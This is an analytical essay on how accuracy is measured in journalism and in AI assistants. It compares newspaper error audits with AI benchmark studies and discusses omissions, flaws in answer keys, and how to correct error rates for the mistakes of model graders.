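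Tillinghast compares the division between objective and subjective errors to the one between what a word denotes and what it connotes, because only a subjective error needs confirmation from someone who knows the events. He takes an example from Lawrence and Grey, who interviewed sources and reporters in the 1960s. A reporter had correctly stated the race of a new school official near the top of a story, but the source thought this overshadowed the official's qualifications and called it overemphasis.

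Many complaints are harder to classify as objective or subjective. William Blankenburg noticed that headlines and misquotations don't fit easily into either category, and Tillinghast moved misquotations to the subjective category after reading the San Jose complaints closely. For example, the adviser to a college newspaper insisted that he had talked about beer and wine advertisements, but the story used the word "liquor". The reporter replied that it was all alcohol. In another dispute, a young entrepreneur said that $30 worth of gold a day was the least a gold-hunter could find, while the story gave it as the average. The reporter's notes had him using the word "average" several times, but nobody can settle the dispute without a recording.

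But some of these disputes are about plain facts. One newspaper reported that a robber walked into a store with a hammer. The shopkeeper complained that the robber had started with a knife, then picked up an axe, and only later found the hammer. This reached the researcher as a complaint about paraphrasing, but what the robber was carrying is a matter of fact.

Moving these categories changes what newspapers appear to get wrong. The table sorts the same 246 San Jose errors by three researchers' rules. The first row is Tillinghast's result, and the other two are recalculated here from his breakdown.

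| Rule | Objective | Subjective |
|---|---|---|
| Tillinghast: misquotations and headlines both subjective | 36% | 63% |
| Berry: misquotations objective, headlines subjective | 46% | 53% |
| Maier: misquotations and headlines both objective | 52% | 47% |

The majority category changes even though the sources' complaints are the same. The last row is approximate, because Maier's questionnaire also had a subjective category for distorted quotations, and some of the San Jose misquotations would have gone there. Classification also affected the results of the large American audit. Porlezza and colleagues mention in a note that Philip Meyer sorted the errors differently from Maier and got somewhat different rates from the same questionnaires.

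Omissions cause a different problem. A fire captain in San Jose told a reporter that bottle rockets were the major cause of fires started by illegal fireworks. The newspaper dropped the qualification and printed that bottle rockets were the major cause of fires in the metropolitan area. The checklist classes this as an omission, and therefore as subjective, but the printed sentence is a factual claim that anyone with the fire department's figures could check.

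The list of objective errors may also be too short. In 1983 Steve Barkin and Mark Levy studied corrections printed in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. Wrong descriptions and explanations made up more than 32 percent of the objective errors, but the audit checklist has no category for either.

Auditors need to know which date's facts to use before they can call even a number wrong. One San Jose source objected that a story reported a 318-vote victory when the margin was 480. The reporter answered that 318 had been correct when he got the figure. The EBU's journalists avoided some of these arguments by judging each AI answer on the facts as they stood that day.

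### What the 61 percent contains

A story can have both kinds of error, so the 48 percent with an objective error and the 46.5 percent with a subjective one overlap. The overlap is their sum minus the share with either kind:

$$48 + 46.5 - 61 = 33.5$$

About a third of all stories therefore had both objective and subjective errors. Another 14.5 percent had only objective errors, 13 percent had only subjective ones, and 39 percent had neither.

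Sources found a subjective error in 70 percent of the stories that had an objective one, but in only 25 percent of the others. About 34 percent of all stories therefore had both (0.48 × 0.70), compared with the 22 percent expected if the two kinds of error were unrelated (0.48 × 0.465). Careless reporting could produce both kinds. An irritated source might also tick more boxes, and some of the boxes nearly duplicate each other. Someone who ticks "misquoted", which counts as objective, could easily also tick "quotes distorted", which counts as subjective.

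Because of this overlap, a test limited to objective errors would still identify almost four fifths of the stories that sources faulted. It would be much worse at showing what was wrong with them, because checking names, dates and numbers doesn't cover the most common complaint, which was that essential information was missing (28 percent of American stories).

The distinction is easily lost in retelling. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) reported that 61 percent of the stories contained "factual inaccuracies", but the figure for factual errors was 48 percent. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl later reported the two figures separately. The EBU's 45 percent is easy to misread in the same way because it also covers missing links and context.

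### What quizzes cannot detect

Short-answer tests such as SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience can detect only objective errors. An answer that just gives the number of games a basketball player appeared in, for example, has no context to omit and nothing to overemphasise. Long answers leave more room for faults such as omission and overemphasis.

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested AI tools on work a reporter might do. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers). They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads and cites them. The questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow request for those arguments from one court case, point by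 point, with testimony and page numbers.

Each tool answered every question three times, with 10, 100 and 300 documents to draw on, except that ChatGPT accepted no more than 100. One researcher checked the resulting 40 answers sentence by sentence. Twelve, or 30 percent, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. (The paper's results section swaps the number of answers from ChatGPT and Gemini, but the rates are the same.) With only 40 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 45 percent, and with only one checker, we can't tell whether someone else would have marked the same sentences.

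The kinds of error are more informative than the rate. Hagar and colleagues started with an existing list of hallucination types, such as wrong numbers and wrong dates, but almost every error they found fell under "miscellaneous". The tools made confident remarks about the documents that nothing in the text supported, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". They also presented people's opinions as fact, so that a senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Hagar and colleagues' conclusion that the models invented interpretations rather than facts is a little too simple, because the checker also found several made-up quotations.

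The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published by the broadcasters behind the EBU audit, has a much longer list. It sorts the failures that journalists found into 38 types, with examples. Fourteen are about sourcing and six are about general behaviour, such as refusing to answer. The other 18 cover accuracy, quotations, context, opinion and editorialising, roughly the same ground as the newspaper checklist.

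The toolkit fills some of the gaps in that checklist. It treats a wrong explanation as an accuracy problem, as Barkin and Levy would have wanted. In one example, ChatGPT blamed a stock market crash in April 2025 on the escalating tariff dispute between the United States and its neighbours. The journalist who checked the answer pointed out that a different set of tariffs, announced on 2 April, caused the crash.

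It also divides misquotation into four types: invented quotations, altered ones, quotations given to the wrong speaker, and copied words without quotation marks. ChatGPT, for example, quoted Justin Trudeau as calling something a "stupid trade war" when he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do". In San Jose, settling a dispute like this could mean weighing one person's memory against another's notes. An AI assistant usually takes its quotations from published text, so a grader can check them word for word against the source. Counting misquotations as objective errors, as Berry did, therefore works better for AI answers than it did for newspapers.

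The toolkit has a separate section on lost attribution, the fault that Hagar and colleagues kept finding. For example, Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated its tariffs as undisputed. A grader can also check for this fault by seeing whether the source attributed the statement to someone.

### Omission and misleading emphasis

The toolkit's best example of a missing detail comes from the Belgian broadcaster VRT. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. But according to the page it cited, only 29 of the 219 had enough data to assess. The answer makes it look as if climate change intensified about 11 percent of the events, when the share was 86 percent among those researchers could assess. A grader who checked the two numbers separately would pass the sentence, because both are correct.

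Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information is difficult to check because it leaves no text to inspect. Hagar's sentence-by-sentence check had this limitation, and so do methods such as FActScore that split an answer into claims.

AI graders are bad at spotting what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a test on clinical notes from which researchers had deliberately removed facts. The best setups caught 25 to 37 percent of the omissions, with false alarms at 3 to 6 percent. Doctors did about as well in an earlier study, but they didn't have the source document. On real notes from commercial products, the AI graders caught more omissions but also raised many more false alarms, so the test percentages don't apply to everyday use.

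This weakness matters because omissions are common. Lin and Welch (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that evaluations now find omissions to be the most frequent failure in AI-written summaries of patient records. Missing information was also the most frequent complaint in the large American audit and the Swiss one. Detecting omissions requires deciding which facts an answer should have included. Lin and Welch trained a model on older summaries by clinicians to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would pick. Their detector then flags those that an AI summary leaves out. It costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary and predicts clinicians' choices better than an AI grader with written instructions. But because it learns from those choices, it also treats facts that clinicians habitually leave out as unimportant.

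COVERAGE-TRACE requires a person to name the fact that matters. Suppose a contract has a notice period of 30 days. The software changes the period to 60 or 90 days in the contract, leaves the summary alone, and measures how likely a language model would be to write that summary from the altered contract. A summary that includes the 30 days becomes much less likely. If the summary leaves out the notice period, the likelihood should barely change, so a small change suggests an omission. Karkehabadi and colleagues warn that the summary's wording also affects the result, so they offer the measure as a supplement to other checks.

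Short texts about the news have the same problem. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines news previews that mislead by leaving things out, and attributes 67 percent of the misleading cases to missing background or conditions. These previews usually kept the article's subject but changed what the article seemed to imply. Adding the missing background often fixed them.

Emphasis is harder to measure than omission. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that AI models changed the framing of a text in 22 percent of cases and gave too much weight to its opening in 6 percent. The researchers detected changes in framing by comparing the sentiment of the summary with that of the original. By that measure, a calm summary of an angry article counts as a distortion, though many readers would consider it an improvement. Giving more weight to the opening of a news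 story may also be appropriate, because reporters put the main points first. These percentages can therefore help compare models, but they are not error rates.

### Errors that the writer inherits

A false statement in a news story may come from the reporter's source. Porlezza and colleagues describe two German studies of such errors. Breiden (2002) traced the errors in reports by the major German press agencies and found that most were already in the press releases the agencies had used. The agencies had mostly handled the material accurately. Baerns (1999) followed agency reports into the daily newspapers and found that about 90 percent of the reports were correct. The newspapers didn't correct the errors in the rest, and so spread them further.

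Those agencies would have scored well on a test of faithfulness to their sources, but their readers still got false information. AI assistants that search the web can fail in the same way. Copilot told a Canadian journalist that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. It accurately cited a 2023 news story, but Sweden had joined in 2024.

A separate measurement is how often assistants rely on bad sources. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) put 100 claims from fact-checking articles to four assistants, posing sometimes as a sceptic and sometimes as a believer. An AI model then compared each statement in the answers with the pages the assistant had cited.

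| Assistant | Supported by any cited page | Supported by a credible source | Supported by an unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.0% | 81.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 75.5% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.8% | 77.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen Chat | 74.1% | 71.6% | 1.0% |

Known unreliable sources account for little of the gap between the first two columns. Most of it probably comes from websites that the credibility database had never rated. Some answers were also much worse than the averages suggest. When Qwen Chat cited an unreliable source, about 60 percent of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sources.

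In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced errors to their origin on a larger scale. For two weeks in February 2026, they took stories from six BBC services (in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) and had an AI model write 2,100 multiple-choice questions about details such as figures, places and quotations. Six chatbots with web search answered 88 percent correctly overall. In a one-day comparison, accuracy fell from 87 to about 70 percent when the answer options were removed.

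Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and took a majority vote. They agreed unanimously on only a little over half, so the shares are approximate:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a different source with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave an answer in an unreadable format | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
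| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused the time or gave outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped or misapplied a qualifier | 1.5% |

The first two rows, both retrieval failures, add up to 71.5 percent. Formatting failures are not factual errors, and excluding them raises the share to 79 percent. When the chatbots found the right article, they almost always read it correctly, which resembles Breiden's finding about the press agencies.

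Some of the answers in the second row may not be false. One question asked what percentage of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, while English-language shipping reports gave 10 to 12 percent, and a chatbot that followed the English reports was marked wrong. Suzgun and colleagues call such answers "smart wrong". The chatbot's answer shows that it missed the Hindi article, which is a real problem for Hindi readers, but not that 7 percent is the true figure.

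Errors can also come from the user. When the researchers put small falsehoods in the questions, accuracy dropped to between 19 and 70 percent, and the most susceptible chatbot accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time. Newspapers rarely have this problem, because their readers don't supply the premises of a story.

Suzgun and colleagues found hardly any dropped qualifiers, while Hagar and colleagues found little except overinterpretation and lost attribution. These results are compatible because a chatbot has plenty of chances to lose an attribution when it summarises the arguments for a ban, but almost none when it answers a multiple-choice question about a place or a figure. The mix of errors therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

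### Whether to report subjective errors

Stray, who wants newsrooms to measure their accuracy continuously, leaves out subjective errors because the category is so complicated. There is a good case for this. In San Jose, reporters accepted about half of the objective complaints against them and almost none of the subjective ones, and Tillinghast concluded that much of what sources call error is a difference of opinion. Some of the complaints he prints support this conclusion. For example, the sponsor of an event commemorating the Emancipation Proclamation objected that the story left out the importance of the occasion and the effect the organisers hoped it would have on young people. It was reasonable to want the newspaper to include these things, but leaving them out was hardly an error.

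Maier argued that subjective errors "should not be dismissed as merely differences in opinion", since sources found them about as common as factual errors and often worse. His claim that they were often worse is weak, because American sources gave both kinds the same average severity, 2.8 out of 7. His better evidence is that subjective errors were more strongly linked with credibility. Much research outside journalism also examines how true statements mislead. *JANUS* (2026), a test of distortion in factually grounded AI writing, draws on studies of "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression.

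The best solution is to report objective and subjective errors separately. Berry found that when reporters had more time, they made fewer objective errors but more subjective ones, a change that a combined rate would have hidden. Similarly, training an AI model to do well on quizzes could reduce the number of wrong dates without making its summaries any less misleading.

Graders can also apply a stricter standard to subjective errors in AI answers than newspaper audits did. A news story doesn't answer a specific question, so each source decides what was essential, often based on their own interests. An AI answer responds to a request, so a grader can count an omission only if the missing fact appears in a document and would have changed what the user learned about their question. The commemoration complaint would fail this test if the user had asked when the event starts. The 29 events ChatGPT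 left out would count for almost anyone asking about climate change.

### A coding scheme applied to one answer

The following rules put these distinctions into practice.

1. Before grading, list the documents that count as evidence and the date on which the answer has to be right.
2. Mark a claim as an objective error if it is false as worded, including when a missing qualifier makes it false.
3. Mark a quotation as an objective error if its words differ from the source. If the words match but the answer misuses them, mark a subjective error.
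4. Mark an omission or a slant as a subjective error only if a fact in the evidence would change the user's conclusion about the question.
5. Record each error as inherited if it was already in the material the model used, and as introduced if it was not.
6. Give each fault one code only.

Suppose a user uploads a county's press release and asks whether Ellerby Bridge, an invented bridge, is open again. The assistant replies:

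> Yes, Ellerby Bridge reopened on 4 May. The bridge dates from 1932 and carries about 9,000 vehicles a day. County engineer Ana Ruiz said the remaining repairs "will be finished by August".

The grader has the press release and the county archive.

| Part of the answer | Evidence | Type | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge has reopened | Press release: open to cars; lorries and buses must still use a diversion | Subjective (omission) | Introduced |
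| 4 May | Press release: 14 May | Objective | Introduced |
| Dates from 1932 | Press release: 1932; archive: 1934 | Objective | Inherited |
| 9,000 vehicles a day | Same figure in both | No error | — |
| "will be finished by August" | Press release: "We hope to finish by August" | Objective (altered quotation) | Introduced |

By these rules, the answer has three objective errors and one subjective error. A grader who checked only faithfulness to the press release would miss the wrong year and count two objective errors. Under Tillinghast's rule, the quotation would count as a subjective error instead of an objective one, making two of each. A quiz question about the reopening date would reveal only one error.

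The omission is the fault most likely to cause trouble, because a lorry driver who trusts the answer will arrive at a bridge he can't cross. It is also the hardest to code. One grader might consider "reopened" false while lorries are still banned and mark an objective error under rule 2, but another might picture a user with a small car and mark nothing. The instructions should therefore also describe the user who is asking.

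## Choosing who judges, and what to do when judges disagree

Two graders can follow the same coding rules and still disagree about whether a bridge has "reopened" when lorries can't use it. Newspaper researchers have mostly left such questions to the news source, though some have used official records or outside checkers instead. Each method tends to find different errors, so an error rate depends partly on who judges.

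### Witnesses, records and outside checkers

A news story's sources can spot errors that anyone else would miss. NewsLab reports that when Kent State University researchers sent questionnaires to people who had appeared in Cleveland television news, one replied that the station had put their name on somebody else. Other viewers would have seen a face with a plausible name and had no reason to doubt the match.

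News sources are much less useful as judges when the mistake began with them. CJR's *Sorry, Wrong Number* (2009) lists five ways that wrong numbers usually get into print, including sources unknowingly giving journalists a wrong figure and sources fudging one on purpose. A source who believes a wrong figure won't see an error in the story that repeats it, and one who fudged the figure has no reason to admit it in a questionnaire.

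Kocher and Shaw's record comparison replaces the witness with an official document that counts as a "verifiable certainty" (Kocher, quoted by Porlezza and colleagues). Two researchers with the same document should nearly always agree. But they leave most of the story unchecked and can't discover a mistake in the document itself. An AI quiz with fixed reference answers is a record comparison and has the same weaknesses.

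Outside checkers can examine the whole story. In the Irish study of 14 newspapers, the researchers' own check found errors in 29 of 54 items, while only 3.4 percent of the 134 news sources who replied to the survey reported serious errors. (No whole number of people makes 3.4 percent of 134, so the percentage probably has a smaller base.)

These results can both be right, because the checkers counted errors of any size, while the survey figure covers serious ones. A newspaper that makes many small errors but few serious ones would do badly with the checkers and well with the sources. The checkers' figure is also imprecise, because with 54 items chance alone can move it by 13 points in either direction. Researchers would have to give both groups the same stories to find out which is stricter.

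Stray argues that the method for counting errors has to be independent of the original reporting, because otherwise nobody learns anything the reporter didn't already know. News sources are only partly independent, since some of the reporting came from them. Reporters aren't independent at all, which is probably why most auditors never asked them. But without the reporter's side, it's hard to tell how many of the sources' complaints were justified.

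### What the San Jose reporters said

Tillinghast asked reporters about the errors that news sources claimed to find in their stories. In the summer of 1980 he spent four weeks in the newsroom that the San Jose *Mercury* and the San Jose *News* shared. He mailed nearly every locally produced story with a byline to a news source and got 270 back. The 47 reporters who had written those stories then filled in questionnaires about each complaint. After he set aside complaints about headlines, which reporters don't usually write, 200 claims of error remained.

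The reporters disputed 78 percent of them. Even when reporters conceded that a story contained mistakes, half the time they thought the source had listed too many. The table shows how often reporters agreed, by type of claim and by type of reporter. It counts misquotations as subjective.

| Group | Claims of error | Reporter agreed | Reporter disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective error | 84 | 46% | 54% |
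| Subjective error | 116 | 5% | 95% |
| Reporter aged 35 or younger | 109 | 14% | 86% |
| Reporter aged 36 or older | 91 | 40% | 60% |
| Under 10 years in journalism | 89 | 16% | 84% |
| 10 years or more | 111 | 33% | 67% |
| Had worked for one or two papers | 59 | 47% | 53% |
| Had worked for three or more | 141 | 16% | 84% |

The first two rows imply that both sides accepted about 39 objective and 6 subjective errors, or 22 percent of all the claims. (In one place Tillinghast treats this as a share of stories.) The other rows imply 25 or 26 percent, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent.

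To explain the sources' mistakes in 44 disputed cases, about 60 percent of the reporters said that the source was too involved in the events to see them clearly, and just under 40 percent said that the source might have had a pet project to promote.

The two sides also disagreed about why errors happen. Of the 89 sources who suggested causes, 54 percent blamed the reporter's haste. Reporters blamed their own carelessness for 68 percent of the errors they admitted. But when Tillinghast asked about newspaper errors in general, only 35 percent of reporters chose carelessness as a likely cause, while 81 percent chose a lack of time to get background information. The newspapers' editors mostly blamed misunderstandings between reporters and sources, though only nine editors answered.

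### When sources tend to be right

In his companion paper, Tillinghast looked at individual complaints to see when the source was probably right. He used only cases in which the source had said exactly what was wrong and the reporter had responded. Eighteen of the cases he printed were objective errors, which he sorted by whether the fact was about the source and whether the source had supplied it.

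Eleven of the 18 facts were about the source, supplied by the source, or both. Reporters admitted ten of those errors, including a misspelled surname and a vice president's title given as executive director. In the eleventh case, a man described himself as a spokesman during a strike, but the reporter maintained that he was the chief negotiator in fact, if not in title. Reporters admitted only two errors in the other seven cases. Eighteen hand-picked cases can't give a reliable rate, but the difference makes sense because people know facts such as the spelling of their own names and may know much less about other details, such as how many shotguns the police were looking for.

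Sources also assessed accuracy fairly well within their own professions. A fire captain, a tree specialist, a judge, a physician and a police officer each complained that the reporter had left out a qualification, and the reporters conceded three of the five complaints.

In one of the two disputed cases, a story had said that a quarantine prohibited people from moving elms into a certain area. The tree specialist pointed out that it also prohibited moving them within the area or out of it. The reporter replied "Semantics" and added that they were both saying the same thing. They weren't, because a reader of the story could have concluded that moving an elm out of the area was allowed.

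In the other case, a story said that a baby should wear a seat belt because its head is so much larger than the rest of its body. The physician explained that the head is larger only in proportion, and said the mistake might have been his own. The reporter stood by the sentence because it came straight from his notes. He may well have recorded the physician's words accurately, but the printed sentence was still false.

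Sources had a weaker case when they complained about the impression a story gave. One story reported that a school principal had requested a transfer, and a supporter of his objected that the school board had forced him out. But when the principal himself judged a later story with the same information, he had no complaint about how it described his departure. If an auditor had sent the story to only one of them, that choice would have determined whether it counted as right or wrong.

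Blankenburg also found that sources go easier on reporters they know, which suggests that a reporter who sees the same officials every week will get a better accuracy score than a stranger with equally good facts. The number of sources in a story may affect its score too. In San Jose, sources found errors in 42 percent of single-source stories and 52 percent of stories with several sources. The single-source stories may have been more accurate, but their sources also had nobody in the story contradicting them, so a newspaper may score better in an audit by printing only one side.

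According to Porlezza and colleagues, Maier found in a 2003 study of mathematical accuracy that sources and reporters often disagreed about what was an error, particularly where there was room for interpretation. For example, one person might call a tax rise from 2 to 3 percent a one-point increase, while another calls it a 50 percent increase, and both are right. CJR reports that most reporters at the Raleigh *News & Observer* did fairly well on a maths test Maier gave them, so poor mathematical skill is probably not the whole explanation for these disagreements.

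### How much of it is opinion

Tillinghast concluded that much perceived error is a difference of opinion. That holds up well for subjective errors, since many of the complaints he prints are about tone or emphasis. For instance, a minister objected that a story about his church relied on former members, and complained that the church had apparently "kicked out its truth tellers and kept its liars".

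His conclusion fits objective errors less well. Reporters disputed about 45 of these claims, and a difference of opinion can't explain a disagreement over how many years had passed since somebody's last raise. Either one side was mistaken or the two were talking about different things, and someone with the payroll records could have found out which.

Reporters are also interested parties. Porlezza and colleagues describe the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, because journalists who thoroughly correct their mistakes may look worse than less careful colleagues. Reporters have the same incentive when they answer a questionnaire about their own stories. An admission of error is better evidence than a denial, since the reporter gains nothing by admitting it.

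Tillinghast saw signs of this in his own data. Reporters over 35 accepted 40 percent of the sources' claims, while younger ones accepted 14 percent. He reasoned that if the sources had been mistaken, all kinds of reporters should have disagreed with them about equally often. The gap suggested to him that there were more errors than reporters would or could admit.

This is suggestive but not conclusive. Older reporters may have covered subjects that attract more complaints about plain facts, which reporters of any age concede more readily. The 200 claims also came from only 47 reporters, so a few stubborn people could account for much of the gap. It is also hard to explain why reporters who had worked for three or more newspapers were much less willing to admit errors than those who had worked for one or two.

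The subject of the story may matter too. Sources found errors in 63 percent of general news stories but only 32 percent of specialist ones, most of which were about education and transport. Tillinghast suggests that reporters and sources are more likely to agree when a subject is narrow and well defined. Earlier researchers had found more errors in specialist news, though, so this pattern may be specific to San Jose.

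The safest reading is that San Jose sources and reporters agreed on 22 percent of the alleged errors and that the rest remain unsettled. Even if every alleged error were real, the true total could be higher, because the sources may have missed some.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Designers of AI quizzes avoid many of these disputes by fixing the reference answers in advance, but the people who write those answers get some wrong. Haas and colleagues had to correct or drop SimpleQA questions when they built SimpleQA Verified, and physicists have since found the same problem in harder tests.

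*TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) presents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, Suvrat Raju began with a problem he had solved but never published, then spent about half a year with colleagues collecting similar problems from physicists around the world. The problems had to be unpublished because a model might have memorised anything already online.

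*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reprints a sample question, which is to find the "central charge" of a particular quantum system. Very few people could judge whether an answer is right, and the person who wrote the problem is an obvious choice. These physicists were in much the same position as news sources, since they were judging answers about work they knew first-hand.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, but the problem-setters initially marked several of those answers wrong. Huxiu reports that when the researchers showed Astra the human solutions to several problems it had supposedly failed, its responses still rejected the human solutions. Several problem-setters then rechecked their calculations and found small mistakes. Each problem was worth two percentage points, so without the recheck the published score would have been noticeably lower.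 The physicists had good reason to prefer their own answers, so their admissions of error are convincing, as the San Jose reporters' were.

A much larger check covers six older physics tests. For Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, nearly 40 auditors, mostly physicists at Yale, reviewed questions in their own subfields. They sorted 308 apparent failures by cause:

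| Test | Apparent failures | Model error | Grader error | Faulty question or reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | — | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | — | 21 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| All six | 308 | 19 | 95 | 194 |

The auditors blamed the model for only 19 of the 308 cases, or 6 percent. Among the other failures, PHYBench's formula-comparison program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, although this equals the reference answer, $\sqrt{6}P/18$. A CritPt question asked for an energy to three decimal places without stating a convention that changes the result by a factor of four.

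The corrected scores are much higher, but not necessarily because of changes to the grading. On HLE-Physics, the physics questions in the well-known test Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the auditors removed 86 of the 202 questions as defective. If the model had scored nothing on those 86, removing them would have raised its score to about 82 percent without any change to the grading, so removal alone can account for the whole increase.

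That would be fine if the auditors had checked every question for defects. But for HLE-Physics and three of the other tests, they reviewed only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. Checks like these can only raise a model's score, because they miss questions where the model's wrong answer matched a wrong reference answer. The TheoPhysEval recheck seems to have had the same bias, since it began with answers that the researchers had marked wrong.

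The auditors also saw the model's answers while they judged the questions, and a fluent derivation might have swayed some of them. Still, they had less at stake than the San Jose reporters, who were defending their own work. Ansari and colleagues also ran out of suitable experts, so they could review only 56 of the 70 CritPt problems.

### Models as graders

Because experts are scarce, most AI evaluations use a model as the grader. Testing how reliable these graders are requires a set of answers already known to be right or wrong. For *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), researchers computed the right answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records on a type of solar cell, then had models grade 4,530 written answers.

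They measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often the grader and the computed truth agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Because kappa corrects for chance agreement, two graders who each pass 90 percent of claims at random will have a kappa of zero, even though they agree 82 percent of the time.

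When Claude Opus graded with the reference answer, its kappa was 0.98, which is almost perfect agreement. Without the reference answer, kappa fell to 0.56, and giving Opus relevant passages from the literature raised it only to 0.58. The smaller models that the researchers ran on their own computers, when grading without reference answers, ranked the systems almost backwards and put models that were hallucinating from memory first.

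The graders were especially bad at rejecting wrong answers that another system had produced by querying a database. Without a reference answer to check against, Claude Opus accepted 46.6 percent of these, and two smaller graders accepted 53.9 and 72.3 percent. Perhaps a precise figure from a database query looks trustworthy even when it is wrong.

This is a hard case for a grader, because an answer computed from thousands of records may not appear in any single passage. A model with web access should do better at checking the year a bridge opened. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about tests without reference answers, such as SAFE or OpenAI's test on flagged conversations, where the grader has to work out the truth itself. The results also explain why faulty reference answers are so harmful, since a grader that follows the answer key almost perfectly will reproduce nearly all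 of its mistakes.

### Broadcasters, and the people an answer describes

If the San Jose pattern carries over to the EBU's broadcasters, they should judge AI answers most reliably on material they supplied. A journalist at VRT can say with authority whether an assistant has misquoted a VRT article or invented a link to one. A complaint that the answer gave too little context, or too much of the assistant's own opinion, is closer to those that San Jose reporters almost always rejected.

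Like the reporters, the broadcasters were judging disputes about their own work. If an assistant contradicts a broadcaster's article, either could be wrong, and the journalist who decides works for the broadcaster. Checking the article against a second outlet would help. On Suzgun and colleagues' question about Indian sailors, for example, a grader given only the BBC's figure of 7 percent would mark down an answer based on other reports.

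An evaluation could get closer to Charnley's method by asking the people an answer describes. The TheoPhysEval physicists did something like this when they judged answers to problems they had already solved. A tester could send an AI biography to its subject, or an AI summary of a scientific paper to one of its authors. The San Jose cases suggest asking the subject of a biography about her job titles and what she told an interviewer, which she can judge well, but not about whether the biography dwells too long on a lawsuit she lost.

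Authors know better than anyone what they measured, and they will notice a dropped qualification as quickly as the tree specialist did. But they may object to a fair summary because it mentions the study's small sample. A questionnaire should therefore ask about facts and fairness separately. A grader should check disputed facts against the paper, since authors can also misremember, as the problem-setters found.

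### Correcting the rate for grader error

No grader is perfect, but a tester who knows how often a grader goes wrong can correct for it. Let $S_e$ be the grader's sensitivity, the share of real errors that it catches, and $S_p$ its specificity, the share of correct claims that it rightly passes. If the true claim-level error rate is $p$, the grader flags a share $S_e\,p$ of all claims rightly and a share $(1-S_p)(1-p)$ wrongly. The observed error rate $q$ is the sum of the two:

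$$q = S_e\,p + (1-S_p)(1-p)$$

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains $p$ gives

$$q = (1-S_p) + p\,(S_e+S_p-1)$$

and therefore

$$p = \frac{q+S_p-1}{S_e+S_p-1}$$

Suppose a grader with 80 percent sensitivity and 98 percent specificity checks 10,000 claims. The table shows the results at three true error rates.

| True error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms | Observed rate | False alarms, of all flags |
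|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 198 | 2.8% | 71% |
| 5% | 400 | 100 | 190 | 5.9% | 32% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 160 | 17.6% | 9% |

At a true error rate of 1 percent, about seven in ten flags are false alarms, because 10,000 claims include 9,900 correct ones that the grader could wrongly flag and only 100 errors it could catch. At 20 percent, only one flag in eleven is a false alarm. The same grader overstates the error rate of an accurate model and understates that of an inaccurate one. False alarms and missed errors cancel out at a true error rate of about 9 percent.

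This also shrinks the measured differences between models. If one model is wrong on 1 percent of claims and another on 4 percent, the grader will report 2.8 and 5.1 percent, so a fourfold gap looks less than twofold. The better model still scores better, provided that the grader is equally strict with both. If it is more lenient towards one model's writing style, the order can change.

The correction is unreliable when errors are rare. An observed rate of 2.8 percent means a true rate of about 1 percent if specificity is 98 percent, but only 0.4 percent if specificity is 97.5 percent. At 97 percent the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. The best models now have error rates in this range. To measure specificity to within half a point, a tester would need to give the grader about 3,000 claims that people have confirmed are correct, and few evaluations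 are likely to do that. A grader with 98 percent specificity would report a 2 percent error rate for a model that made no errors, the same rate that OpenAI briefly published for GPT-6 Astra.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the kind of claim. In the solar-cell study, Claude Opus without a reference answer had a sensitivity of only 53 percent on answers from database queries. AI graders checking clinical notes for missing facts caught about 30 percent of the omissions, with a false alarm rate of around 5 percent. At those rates, the denominator of the correction is only 0.25, so any uncertainty in the observed error rate becomes four times as large. Testers should therefore measure a grader on the same kinds of claims it will judge, and correct the rates of objective and subjective errors separately.

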